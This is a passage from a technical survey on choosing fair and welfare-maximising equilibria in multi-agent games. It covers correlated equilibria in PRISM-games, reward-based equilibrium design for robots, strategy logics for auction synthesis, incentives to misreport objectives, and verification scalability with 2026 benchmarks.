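| Smallest gap, Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.5 |
| Smallest gap, correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest when car 2 yields to the others. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a coin toss decides whether car 2 yields or cars 1 and 3 do. In the fair Nash equilibrium, car 1 always yields, car 3 yields 98.5% of the time and car 2 yields 86% of the time, so usually nobody moves. This leaves all three cars worse off than in the equilibrium with the highest sum, including car 2, which the fairness criterion was meant to help.

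This can happen because the criterion ignores how high the payoffs are. In chicken, the best device ties with a coin toss, although the device gives each player 5.25 and the coin toss gives each 4.5. A designer could use total welfare to break such ties, or maximise the lowest payoff instead of minimising the gap. In the three-car game, maximising the lowest payoff would rule out the fair Nash equilibrium.

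Fairness is also slower to compute in PRISM-games. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the highest payoff with implications of the form "if agent i's payoff is at least as high as everyone else's, it is the highest". A linear solver can't handle these, so the tool uses the SMT solver Z3, which is slower at optimisation. But the implications are unnecessary. It is enough to minimise M − m subject to

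m ≤ agent i's expected payoff ≤ M

for every agent i, because minimising pushes M down to the highest payoff and m up to the lowest. This is an ordinary linear program, so fairness should cost little more to compute than welfare.

### Stochastic games

For stochastic games, PRISM-games works through the states as before, but solves each one-shot game for the chosen type of equilibrium and criterion. The device draws new recommendations at every step. For two users who each want to send a packet as soon as possible, the designer can write:

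⟨⟨usr₁ : usr₂⟩⟩ (CE, SF) min=? ( R[F sent₁] + R[F sent₂] )

CE stands for correlated equilibrium and SF for social fairness, and R is the expected time. The tool chooses the equilibrium for its fairness but still returns the sum of the two times. A threshold in the formula therefore applies to the sum, and the designer cannot require the gap between the times to be below a given value.

Drawing the signal during the game instead of before it can change what the agents do. In an example from Forges and Ray, agent 1 can end the game, which gives both agents 3, or continue to a stage with two good outcomes, worth (7, 2) and (2, 7). If a coin toss after agent 1's decision chooses between them, each agent's expected payoff from continuing is 4.5, so agent 1 continues. If agent 1 knew before deciding that the coin had selected (2, 7), it would end the game to get 3 instead of 2.

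However, signals do not fix the weakness of choosing equilibria one stage at a time. In the two-stage game with a Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithm still finds a total of 8 instead of 12, because defecting remains better whatever the device recommends. In their 2022 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe these equilibria as locally optimal.

Fairness has the same problem. Suppose that in the first stage A gets 2 and B gets 0, whatever they do, and that the second stage has equilibria with payoffs (2, 2) and (1, 3). The algorithm chooses (2, 2) because it is fairer when only payoffs from the second stage on are counted, so the final payoffs are (4, 2). Choosing (1, 3) would have made them equal, at (3, 3).

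### Results of the case studies

The next table gives analysis times in seconds for some of the stochastic games, with a two-hour limit. A dash means the paper's table gives no time.

| Model | Agents | States | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,043 | 59 | – |
| Aloha | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,937 | over limit |
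| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 565 | 178 | – |
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 72 | 35 | – |
| Investors | 3 | 83,081 | over limit | 79 | 861 |

In Aloha, users of a shared channel each try to send one packet, and a user whose transmission fails may have to wait before trying again. The users already take turns in the best Nash equilibrium, so adding a signal doesn't reduce the total expected time. However, users who go later in that equilibrium wait longer. In the fair correlated equilibrium, the signal determines who sends next, and all users have the same expected wait. This changes the total by less than 2%. With two users and no signal, fairness increases the total by more, because both users randomise and sometimes collide.

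Even the loss of up to 2% is avoidable. The users are interchangeable, so a device could draw their order at random once, at the start, and they could then follow the best Nash equilibrium in that order. All would have the same expected time, and the total would not change. The algorithm does not find this solution because it is also designed to equalise the remaining times at every later state.

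In power control with two phones, the best Nash and correlated equilibria coincide, so one phone still does better than the other. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a coin toss determines which phone raises its power first, and both have the same expected quality. With three phones, the signal also improves the total quality. If an attempt to raise the power fails, the signal can determine which phone tries next. Without it, the phones decide independently and may interfere with one another.

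In a public good game over three months, the signal increased both individual and total capital, and fairness reduced the total only slightly. The signal also improved returns in a model of investors in a random stock market. Fairness lowered some investors' returns, but the loss was limited, particularly with a signal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

### Who supplies the signal

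A traffic controller, a base station or an online platform could run the device. The agents must trust it to use the announced probabilities and keep the recommendations private, and trust one another to obey. In chicken, going is better than yielding exactly when the other car yields with probability above 2/3. A car told to go should yield if it thinks the other will disobey more than a third of the time. A car told to yield should go if it suspects that the other is told to yield even slightly more often than announced, and if both cars do this, they crash.

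The best device has no margin for such suspicions, because a car told to yield is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If the device instead tells both cars to yield with probability 0.4, then when one car is told to yield, the other yields with probability 0.57. Obeying is then strictly better, and the total falls only from 10.5 to 10.2.

Forges and Ray review experiments with people, including a game of chicken in which Duffy and Feltovich found that players followed about 75% of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't. In the version Bone and colleagues tested, each player gets 14 if both yield and 2 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11. With private recommendations, people followed 75% of those to yield and 65% of those to go. If the other player yields 75% of the time, going and yielding both give 13.25 on average,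 so people who yielded when told to go lost nothing on average.

People may also object to the outcome of a fair draw. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal (2018) show in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations* that someone who dislikes inequality enough can rationally disobey a recommendation that leaves them much worse off than the other player, even if both had equal prospects before the draw. Social fairness equalises only expected payoffs, so after the coin toss between the three cars, some still get 5 and others −5.

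If agents make a binding commitment to follow their recommendations before seeing them, the equilibrium conditions are weaker and define a coarse correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray describe a game in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 3, while a device that both accept in advance gives each 4. In an experiment, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted a similar device, but a programmer can build such a commitment into software. Committing in advance brings no gain in chicken, because the two kinds of equilibrium are the same when each agent has only two actions.

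Under suitable assumptions, agents can achieve the same outcomes without a device by exchanging messages. They can also do without one by using regret matching, a learning rule that makes an agent more likely to switch to actions that would have served it better in the past. The frequencies of their joint actions then approach the set of correlated equilibria. This set includes bad equilibria as well as good ones, so the designer can no longer choose the best.

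A device also needs information about the agents' payoffs. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that observes only whether agents follow its recommendations. If agents sometimes take any action at least as good for them as the recommended one, not just their best action, the platform can learn enough to make recommendations that they will follow.

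But this doesn't reveal total welfare. If we triple all of one agent's payoffs, the agent behaves exactly as before. The same is true if we add a bonus or penalty that depends only on what the others do, since the agent can't influence it. So an agent's choices don't show how much it suffers from other agents' actions.

### Whether payoffs can be added

The choice of unit can change which equilibrium has the highest total payoff. In the three-car game, tripling car 2's payoffs does not change the equilibria. But the total is now 5 − 15 + 5 = −5 when car 2 yields and −5 + 15 − 5 = 5 when the other two yield, which reverses their original order.

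Probabilities of success share a scale, but adding them still treats every agent's objective as equally important, however easy it is to meet. Suppose a delivery robot wants to deliver a parcel eventually and an ambulance wants to reach a hospital within ten minutes. The robot and the ambulance succeed with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50 in one equilibrium, and 0.80 and 0.65 in another. The first equilibrium, which is better for the robot, has the higher sum, 1.49 against 1.45. If the robot's owner adds a deadline that lowers its probabilities to 0.60 and 0.50 in the same two equilibria, the second has the higher sum, 1.15 against 1.10, even though the designer has never decided how much either task matters.

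The sum also ignores how payoffs are distributed, so it can be high even if one agent always fails.

Economists have long debated whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, the only rules that turn individual rankings into a social ranking and satisfy a few mild conditions are those that always follow one person's preferences. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use information about how people's well-being compares. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) applies this literature to limits on the electricity that small producers feed into the grid. It cites a result by Sen and others that the impossibility remains even when each person's utility is measured, if each is measured on a separate scale.

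To add agents' payoffs, we must be able to compare their gains and losses, but not their payoff levels. If we add 10 to all of car 2's payoffs, every total rises by 10 and the ranking stays the same. But the gap between the highest and lowest payoff can change, so social fairness requires more comparability than the sum does, and switching to it doesn't answer the objection.

The case for maximising the sum of payoffs is strongest when they have a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that a planner who accepts conditions like Arrow's will then always maximise the sum. Packets on a shared channel and minutes of delay within one company's fleet are arguably such units. If each vehicle in the fleet is equally likely to take each role, the highest sum also gives every vehicle the highest expected payoff. Money can be an unreliable unit. The same paper gives an example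 in which adding up monetary measures of utility leads to the wrong policy. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* notes that wholesale markets treat a unit of energy as equally valuable to everyone, but that this is hard to justify for households.

When agents' payoffs have no common unit, a designer can maximise Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains over a baseline. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves that tripling one agent's payoffs doesn't change which outcome is best, because it triples the product for every outcome. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) likewise finds that changing one agent's unit affects the measure of how much welfare agents lose by acting selfishly if welfare is the sum, but not if it is the product.

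The product depends on the baseline instead. For the three cars, with a baseline of −10, which each car gets when nobody moves, the best device has car 2 yield with probability 5/6. With a baseline of −5, which a car gets for yielding to another, the probability is 2/3.

A designer who prefers the sum can test how much the choice of unit matters. In the three-car game, letting car 2 yield gives the highest total as long as car 2's payoffs count for less than twice as much as the others'. A designer who is confident that the weight is below two does not need to know the exact exchange rate.

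## Changing incentives and rules to reach a welfare target

So far, the designer has had to choose among a game's existing equilibria. If none of them reaches the welfare target, or if the agents may settle on a bad one, the remaining option is to change the game. The designer can keep the rules and pay the agents to behave differently, or write new rules, as the organiser of an auction does.

### Paying two robots to stay apart

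Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) study the first option, which they call equilibrium design, in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. The game is deterministic, and each agent uses a finite-memory strategy to maximise its mean payoff. The designer wants the run to satisfy a temporal formula that the agents do not care about, and can steer them by adding a reward to any agent's payoff in any state, within a fixed budget.

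In their example, two robots carry parcels on a grid three squares wide and two squares high. Robot 1 goes back and forth between the corners (0,0) and (2,1), and robot 2 between (2,0) and (0,1). They can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and each arrival adds 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the middle squares, (1,0) or (1,1). A robot that always takes a shortest route gets −1 on the first move of each trip and 2 on the second, for a mean payoff of 1/2.

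Neither robot's payoff depends on what the other does, so any combination of shortest routes is a Nash equilibrium. In some equilibria the robots use different middle squares and never meet, but in others they keep meeting at (1,1), where they might collide.

To exclude the bad equilibria, the designer pays robot 1 an extra 1 whenever it arrives from (1,0), and robot 2 an extra 1 whenever it arrives from (1,1). Robot 1 then faces these payoffs:

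| Robot 1's route | Payoffs over a round trip | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) both ways | −1, 3, −1, 3 | 1 |
| (1,0) one way, (1,1) the other | −1, 3, −1, 2 | 3/4 |
| (1,1) both ways | −1, 2, −1, 2 | 1/2 |

In every equilibrium, robot 1 therefore ends up using only (1,0), and robot 2 only (1,1). From then on their routes have no square in common, so they cannot meet. They may still meet a few times at the start, because a mean payoff does not depend on any finite part of the run. The result also requires finite memory. With unlimited memory, a robot could use the wrong square less and less often without lowering its average, and the two could keep meeting forever.

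The cost of a reward scheme is the sum of all the rewards it offers. The four rewards in this example add up to 4. (In the formal model, a state records both robots' positions, so the same offer covers several states and costs more.) The budget limits this sum, not the total the robots collect over time. Together they collect 1 per step, so if the rewards were cash, the designer would pay out the full 4 every four steps.

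### Weak and strong implementation

A reward scheme is a weak implementation of a formula if at least one equilibrium of the new game satisfies the formula. It is a strong implementation if the new game has an equilibrium and every equilibrium satisfies the formula. In the grid, the robots already have equilibria in which they never meet, so rewards are needed only for a strong implementation. A scheme that leaves the game with no equilibrium is not a strong implementation, whereas a game with no equilibrium passes EVE's A-Nash check trivially.

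The algorithm for weak implementation extends the punishment method:

1. Guess a reward scheme within the budget, and a punishment strategy against each agent.
2. Compute the most that each agent i can get once the others punish it, zᵢ.
3. Delete all joint actions from which agent i could deviate and get more than zᵢ.
4. Look for a run in what remains that satisfies the formula and gives each agent i at least zᵢ.

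For strong implementation, the last step checks that some run gives every agent at least zᵢ and that no such run violates the formula.

"Guess" is a convention of complexity theory, and a real program has to search through the possible schemes. With two agents, ten states and a budget of 4, there are 10,626 of them, and raising the budget to 10 increases the number to about 30 million.

The table gives the complexity of the main problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm can solve with calls to an NP solver. Strong implementation with GR(1) formulas is in this class because the algorithm guesses a scheme and then checks all the resulting equilibria.

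| Problem | LTL formula | GR(1) formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest budget, weak | FPSPACE-complete | FP^NP-complete |
| Smallest budget, strong | FPSPACE-complete | FP^Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The F marks problems whose answer is a number instead of yes or no. E-Nash with an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete for such agents too, so designing the rewards does not raise the complexity class.

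GR(1) is easier because a linear program can replace the search for a run. Its variables count how often a repeating cycle uses each transition. The constraints make the cycle enter each state as often as it leaves it, give each agent i an average of at least zᵢ, and pass through the states that the formula requires the run to visit infinitely often. A second program covers runs on which the formula holds because one of its assumptions fails.

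### Adding a welfare threshold

A scheme that meets the formula may be unfair, because the designer could spend the whole budget on one agent. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore add a threshold t for social welfare, measured as either the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff.

When welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, the algorithm adds a dummy agent that has no influence on the game and whose payoff in each state is the sum of the others' payoffs. It then looks for a run on which the dummy's mean payoff is at least t. The printed definition of the dummy's payoffs leaves out the added rewards, but the algorithm can include them once it has guessed the scheme. When welfare is the lowest payoff, the algorithm needs no dummy and requires every agent to get at least t.

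The two thresholds can give different results on the grid. Suppose each move uses two units of robot 2's energy instead of one. Without rewards, robot 2's mean payoff is then −1/2, while robot 1's is still 1/2. The sum meets a threshold of 0, even though robot 2 will run out of charge if payoffs represent battery charge. A threshold of 0 on the lowest payoff rules this out. The extra 1 per arrival that keeps the robots apart also raises robot 2's mean payoff to 0.

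Welfare here includes the added rewards but does not subtract their cost to the designer. In the original example, the rewards raise total welfare from 1 to 2, but the robots deliver no more parcels than before. The whole increase is a transfer from the designer, who may not regard it as an improvement.

### What the welfare proofs establish

Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that adding a welfare threshold t leaves every complexity class for weak and strong implementation unchanged. Their definition of the problem requires every equilibrium of the new game to have welfare of at least t. This is a strong guarantee, but they do not test for it in their proofs.

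For weak implementation, the modified algorithm accepts a scheme if a single equilibrium satisfies the formula and reaches t. This can give the wrong answer, as in a stag hunt where the hunters choose once and then receive the resulting payoffs at every step. Suppose the budget is zero, the formula is always true and t is 7. The correct answer is no, because hunting hare together is an equilibrium with a welfare of 6, but the algorithm returns yes because it finds the stag equilibrium, with a welfare of 8.

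For strong implementation, the modified algorithm checks that some equilibrium reaches t and that every equilibrium that reaches t satisfies the formula. It ignores equilibria below t, so these can violate the formula. If the formula is "the hunters hunt stag infinitely often", the algorithm ignores the hare equilibrium, which violates the formula but is below t, and again answers yes.

The proofs for weak implementation therefore establish the more optimistic result that a designer can decide, without moving to a higher complexity class, whether some reward scheme creates at least one equilibrium that satisfies the formula and reaches the welfare target.

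Most of the complexity results are easy to repair so that they cover the guarantee in the definition. The algorithm must also check that no equilibrium has welfare below t. With LTL formulas, this still takes only polynomial memory. Strong implementation with GR(1) formulas stays in Σ₂ᵖ because the algorithm already examines all equilibria.

Weak implementation with GR(1) formulas is the exception. Any game G with mean payoffs can be given a first step in which two of its agents each choose to play or to stay out. G starts only if both play. Otherwise, every agent of G gets less than it could ever get in G. An extra agent with no moves receives a payoff that puts total welfare above t if G does not start and below t if it does.

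Staying out together is always an equilibrium, because neither agent can start G alone. All equilibria of the new game therefore reach t exactly when G itself has no equilibrium. Deciding whether G has one is NP-hard, so the guaranteed version of the problem is coNP-hard even with a budget of zero and a trivial formula. It cannot be NP-complete, as the paper states, unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

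### Rewards that ignore history

The rewards depend only on the current state, which limits what they can achieve. Suppose a drone can leave its hangar by crossing a runway or by flying round it, both routes lead to the same patrol, and the designer wants the drone never to cross the runway. A bonus for flying round is collected only once, so it adds nothing to a long-run average, and the drone receives any reward during the patrol whichever route it took. Rewards therefore can't make the drone prefer flying round, so no budget is large enough for a strong implementation.

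Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always enforce safety properties, and suggest using a finite-state machine to compute rewards from the history. There are infinitely many such machines, so an algorithm could no longer guess one from a finite set. For a single safety property, the designer can more simply add a flag to the model that records whether the drone has ever crossed the runway, and give a bonus only while the flag is unset.

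Their method also assumes that the designer knows the agents' payoffs and that the game involves no chance. In 2024, they expected that an efficient implementation would be possible, for example as an extension of EVE.

### Equilibrium and welfare in one formula

Equilibrium design treats the temporal formula, the equilibrium condition and the welfare threshold separately, and a designer who asks a different question may need a new algorithm. A sufficiently expressive logic can combine all three in one formula.

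*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) presents a logic in which a formula can require a group of agents to have a joint strategy that satisfies a temporal property and keeps certain long-run averages above fixed thresholds, whatever the other agents do. One of these averages can be social welfare. But an equilibrium condition has to compare an agent's payoff from deviating with its payoff in the proposed profile, which varies with the profile and so is not a fixed threshold.

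SL[F], the logic that *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* introduced, can make this comparison. It extends Strategy Logic, in which ∃x means "there is a strategy x" and (a, x) means "agent a uses strategy x". Formulas in SL[F] take values between 0 and 1:

- "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" turns v into 1 − v.
- F φ is the highest value that φ takes during the run, and G φ is the lowest.
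- ∃x takes the highest value that any strategy can achieve, and ∀x takes the lowest.
- Formulas can also use other functions, such as an average or a comparison that returns 1 or 0.

If agent i wants to maximise the value of φᵢ, the profile x₁, …, xₙ is a Nash equilibrium when the following formula has the value 1:

NE(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁, x₁) … (aₙ, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ [ (∃y (aᵢ, y) φᵢ) ≤ φᵢ ].

The left side of the inequality is the best agent i can do by switching strategies. If a formula takes the difference between the two sides instead of comparing them, its value is the agent's possible gain, which gives the ε of an ε-equilibrium.

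Social welfare can now be part of the specification:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (a₁, x₁) … (aₙ, xₙ) [ NE(x₁, …, xₙ) ∧ average(φ₁, …, φₙ) ].

The bracket equals the agents' average payoff if the profile is an equilibrium and 0 otherwise, so the whole formula gives the welfare of the best equilibrium. To get the worst equilibrium's welfare, we replace ∃ with ∀ and the bracket with "not NE, or average". In the stag hunt with all payoffs divided by 4, the best welfare is 1 and the worst is 0.75. Both formulas consider only strategies without randomisation, and the second has the value 1 if there is no equilibrium.

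Checking an SL[F] formula on a given game is decidable, but it is (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete for formulas with k nested strategy quantifiers, so each additional level of nesting can add another exponential to the running time.

### Truthfulness as a formula

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions into a decision and payments. In an auction, the decision is who gets the item. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) models a mechanism as a game that always reaches a final state, and uses a variant of SL[F] to check its properties. Values in this variant run from −1 to 1, so payments can go in either direction, and −1 stands for "false".

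Each agent a has a private type θₐ, which determines how much it values each possible decision. Its utility is the value of the decision to it minus its payment:

utilₐ = vₐ(decision, θₐ) − payₐ.

The formula F(final ∧ utilₐ) gives the agent's utility at the end of the game. Before the end, "final" has the value −1, the lowest possible, so earlier states cannot affect the result. The equilibrium formula stays the same except that this expression replaces φᵢ.

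A mechanism is efficient if its decision has the highest total value to the agents:

Σₐ vₐ(decision, θₐ) = maxₓ Σₐ vₐ(x, θₐ).

Payments do not appear, because they only transfer money. The logic caps sums at 1, so the designer has to scale the values down first. Otherwise, totals of 1.2 and 1.6 would both count as 1.

Truthfulness applies to mechanisms in which each agent's only action is to report a type. Reporting the true type must be a dominant strategy. If sₐ is the truthful strategy, the formula is

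∀t [ (a, tₐ)(others, t₋ₐ) F(final ∧ utilₐ) ≤ (a, sₐ)(others, t₋ₐ) F(final ∧ utilₐ) ],

and it must have the value 1 for every agent and every combination of types.

Suppose A values an item at 0.8, and B values it at 0.5 and bids honestly. The highest bidder pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

| A reports | Winner | A's utility, first price | A's utility, second price |
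|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | B | 0 | 0 |

The first-price auction fails the truthfulness formula because A gains 0.2 by reporting 0.6. If A does not know B's value, it may report too low a value and lose the item, which reduces the total value from 0.8 to 0.5. The second-price auction satisfies the formula because A's report affects only whether A wins, not the price it pays, so A can do no better than report honestly.

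Maubert and colleagues prove that checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete if strategies depend only on the current state. Each strategy is then a finite table, and an algorithm can try the tables one at a time, reusing the same memory. They consider such strategies sufficient for many auctions, where the state can record the current price and the remaining bidders.

### Synthesising an auction

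*Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm to generate the rules of a game from an SL[F] formula. The formula may describe some of the rules and the equilibria that the designer wants. The algorithm produces a game in which the formula has the highest possible value.

The algorithm relies on the formula having only finitely many possible values, which holds if the basic quantities in the game, such as prices, can take only finitely many values. It goes through the formula's possible values from highest to lowest and checks whether some game reaches each value. For this check, it builds an automaton that accepts tree-shaped descriptions of suitable games. If the automaton accepts any tree, the algorithm can turn an accepted tree into a finite game.

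In general, no algorithm can decide whether a suitable game exists. Mittelmann and colleagues prove that the problem becomes decidable in two cases, both with a fixed finite set of values:

- The designer fixes the set of available actions in advance.
- The agents take turns.

They illustrate the first case with a Japanese auction, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder either accepts the new price or drops out. Eight rules describe the start, the price increases, the winner and the payments. A ninth requires that, for every combination of types, some Nash equilibrium is efficient and leaves no agent with negative utility. They prove that a mechanism exists that satisfies all nine rules completely.

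The second case is an English auction in which two bidders take turns raising the price. Here the formula includes welfare itself as a quantity to maximise, defined as the total value of the decision in the best equilibrium. The designer does not know the bidders' types in advance, so the formula takes the lowest welfare over all combinations of types, and the synthesised rules make this minimum as high as possible.

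Both specifications constrain only the best equilibrium, so they would allow bad ones too. The designer could instead use ∀ to cover all equilibria. The specifications also choose a separate equilibrium for each combination of types, as if the bidders knew one another's values. In practice they usually don't, and *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) points out that Strategy Logic becomes undecidable in general when agents have imperfect information.

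Synthesis for the two auctions takes triply exponential time in the length of the formula, or doubly exponential time without the equilibrium requirements. The formulas are short, but the paper reports no implementation.

Adjusting an existing system may be more practical than designing a new one. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university whose selection procedure seems unfair. Its logic describes small changes to a game: relabelling a state, redirecting a transition or adding a state. Checking what a group of agents can achieve after given changes takes only polynomial time. However, the logic extends one that cannot express Nash equilibria, and its formulas have no numerical values for measuring welfare.

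### Why agents may misreport their objectives

A designer who maximises welfare needs to know the agents' objectives, and often has to ask the agents for them. But the answers influence which equilibrium the designer chooses, so an agent may gain by lying.

The simplest lie is to exaggerate. In the game with three cars at an intersection, tripling car 2's payoffs changes which equilibrium has the highest total payoff but not how car 2 behaves. Car 2's owner can therefore report triple the real payoffs and get 5 instead of −5, and the designer cannot detect the lie by watching the car. The other owners have the same incentive, and if everyone exaggerates, the designer learns little about the real payoffs from the reports.

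Measuring payoffs as probabilities of success rules out this lie, but an agent can still report a stricter objective than it really has. Suppose robot A really wants to arrive within ten steps but claims to need to arrive within eight. The designer has to choose between two equilibria, X and Y:

| | A's real probability | A's probability with the false deadline | B's probability | Real sum | Reported sum |
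|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If A is honest, the designer chooses X. If A reports the false deadline, the designer chooses Y, which raises A's real probability of success from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the real sum from 1.5 to 1.4.

Equilibrium design has the same weakness, because Gutierrez and colleagues do not require their reward schemes to give agents a reason to be honest. Suppose the designer guarantees each robot on the grid a mean payoff of at least 0. If robot 2 is honest, it gets 1/2 and needs no rewards. If it claims that each move costs 2 instead of 1, the designer has to add a reward of 1 to each arrival, and robot 2's real payoff rises to 1.

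Payments can remove the incentive to lie if each agent pays for the loss it causes the others. In the example with X and Y, B would get 0.9 if the designer considered only B. A's false report reduces this to 0.6, so A pays 0.3. Its net payoff from lying is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 if it is honest. The second-price auction follows the same principle, because the winner pays what the item was worth to the next bidder. The payments depend only on the reports, so they do not affect which strategies are in equilibrium afterwards. But the designer must express a probability of success in money, which brings back the problem of comparing payoffs.

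The payments also need not add up to zero. If both robots are honest, the designer chooses X and A pays nothing. B pays 0.2, because A would have got 0.8 instead of 0.6 if the designer had considered only A. Giving the money back to the agents can restore the incentive to lie. Mittelmann and colleagues cite results by Green and Laffont and by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which show that in general no mechanism can both be efficient in equilibrium and balance the payments. A designer who needs balanced payments can make balance a rule and seek the highest welfare still possible, as in the English auction's formula, instead of requiring full efficiency.

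## How large a system can be verified

An exact method has to examine every state the agents could reach, whether a designer selects one of a game's equilibria or changes the game's rules. So far this has kept models small. EVE took more than an hour on a game with 256 states, NVI ran out of time in some five-car runs, and Nash-Q finished only one of eight test games. The limit has several causes, and addressing one can leave the others in place.

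### Why models grow so fast

Suppose n cars each drive along their own road of ten cells, and at every step each car either tries to move forward or waits. A state records the positions of all the cars, so there are 10ⁿ states. Each state has 2ⁿ joint actions, and an algorithm has to consider every pair of a state and a joint action.

| Cars | States | Joint actions | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
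| 2 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |

Each additional car multiplies the number of pairs by 20. A laptop can easily handle five cars, but with ten, storing one 8-byte number for each pair would take about 80 terabytes.

The two kinds of growth are separate. As *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* points out, the transition table grows exponentially only with the number of agents that have a real choice in the same state. If at most two of the ten cars are ever close enough to the junction to have a choice, each state has at most four joint actions, and the number of pairs of a state and a joint action falls from 10 trillion to 40 billion, although there are still 10 billion states.

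Objectives that depend on the past increase the number of states. If each of five cars needs an automaton with four states to track its objective, the automata have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint states, and the model can grow from 100,000 states to about 100 million. Even with one car, a long formula can produce a huge automaton. PRISM-games avoids most of this growth by accepting only simple objectives, for which it needs to record little more than whether each agent has succeeded, failed or done neither.

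Finally, the algorithm may have to solve a hard equilibrium problem in each state. A car with two actions can use either one or randomise over both, so five cars have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of action sets. If each car has its own objective, PRISM-games may have to solve a nonlinear problem for every combination in every state, or about 24 million problems for each step of the time limit. If one group of cars plays against the rest, PRISM-games only has to solve one linear program per state.

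Accepting approximate answers doesn't remove this difficulty. The approximate algorithm in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* takes exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even if agents take turns and do not randomise. The algorithm relies on strategies that stop using memory after a certain number of steps. For a game with ten non-final states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.05, that number is about 500 billion in the proof. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that the theory is still far from a practical tool.

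### Games with uncertain probabilities

The most recent measurements for PRISM-games come from He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They also remove one of the tool's less realistic requirements, that users know every transition probability exactly. Users instead give an interval, such as a probability between 0.89 and 0.91 that a robot's move succeeds.

A fictitious extra agent, "nature", picks the actual probabilities from the intervals, separately for each state and joint action. In the analysis with a hostile opponent, nature sides with the opponent. If the agents have different objectives that are not directly opposed, nature has no obvious side to take, so in He and Parker's analysis it minimises the agents' total welfare. For example, if a move leads to a state with a total of 2 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, nature sets the probability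 of success to 0.89, the lowest value in its interval, and the expected total is 1.89. This minimum is a lower bound on welfare for all probabilities in the intervals, as long as the agents follow their strategies.

A robust equilibrium is a profile that is an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities in the intervals. A game may have no robust equilibrium even if it has an equilibrium for each particular choice. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can take one of two routes, which succeed with probabilities p and q, both between 0.89 and 0.91. If p is larger, the agent should always take the first route, and if q is larger, the second. No strategy is best in both cases, not even a random one, because the agent would still gain by always taking the better route. If we tolerate gains of up to ε = 0.01, tossing a coin is a robust ε-equilibrium, because the agent can gain at most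 0.01 by switching to the better route.

The same example shows why minimising welfare does not test stability. To minimise welfare, nature sets the probability of success to 0.89 on whichever route the agent takes. The agent is then indifferent between the routes, so always taking the first appears to be an equilibrium. But if the true probabilities are 0.89 for the first route and 0.91 for the second, the agent can gain 0.02 by switching.

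He and Parker's algorithm therefore filters the equilibria it finds at each state. It fixes one agent's strategy and computes the most the other could gain by deviating under the probabilities most favourable to the deviation. If this gain exceeds ε, it discards the equilibrium. It keeps the remaining equilibrium with the highest total, and stops if none remain.

This happened in one of their benchmarks, in which two robots each minimise their expected number of steps. He and Parker report that the game has no robust equilibrium, but the algorithm's failure alone doesn't prove this. Like the original method in PRISM-games, the algorithm fixes one equilibrium for each later state before it computes those for earlier states. A different choice at a later state could have left a robust equilibrium at the state where it stopped.

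### Benchmarks from 2026

He and Parker took existing PRISM-games models and widened each probability strictly between 0 and 1 into an interval, usually by 0.01 in both directions. They used a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the time in seconds to analyse two robots that cross a square grid within a time limit equal to the grid's side length.

| Grid | States | Hostile, exact probabilities | Hostile, intervals | Equilibrium, exact probabilities | Equilibrium, intervals |
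|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 226 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 8×8 | 3,970 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 54.7 |
| 12×12 | 20,450 | 3.90 | 7.21 | 8.55 | 2,896 |

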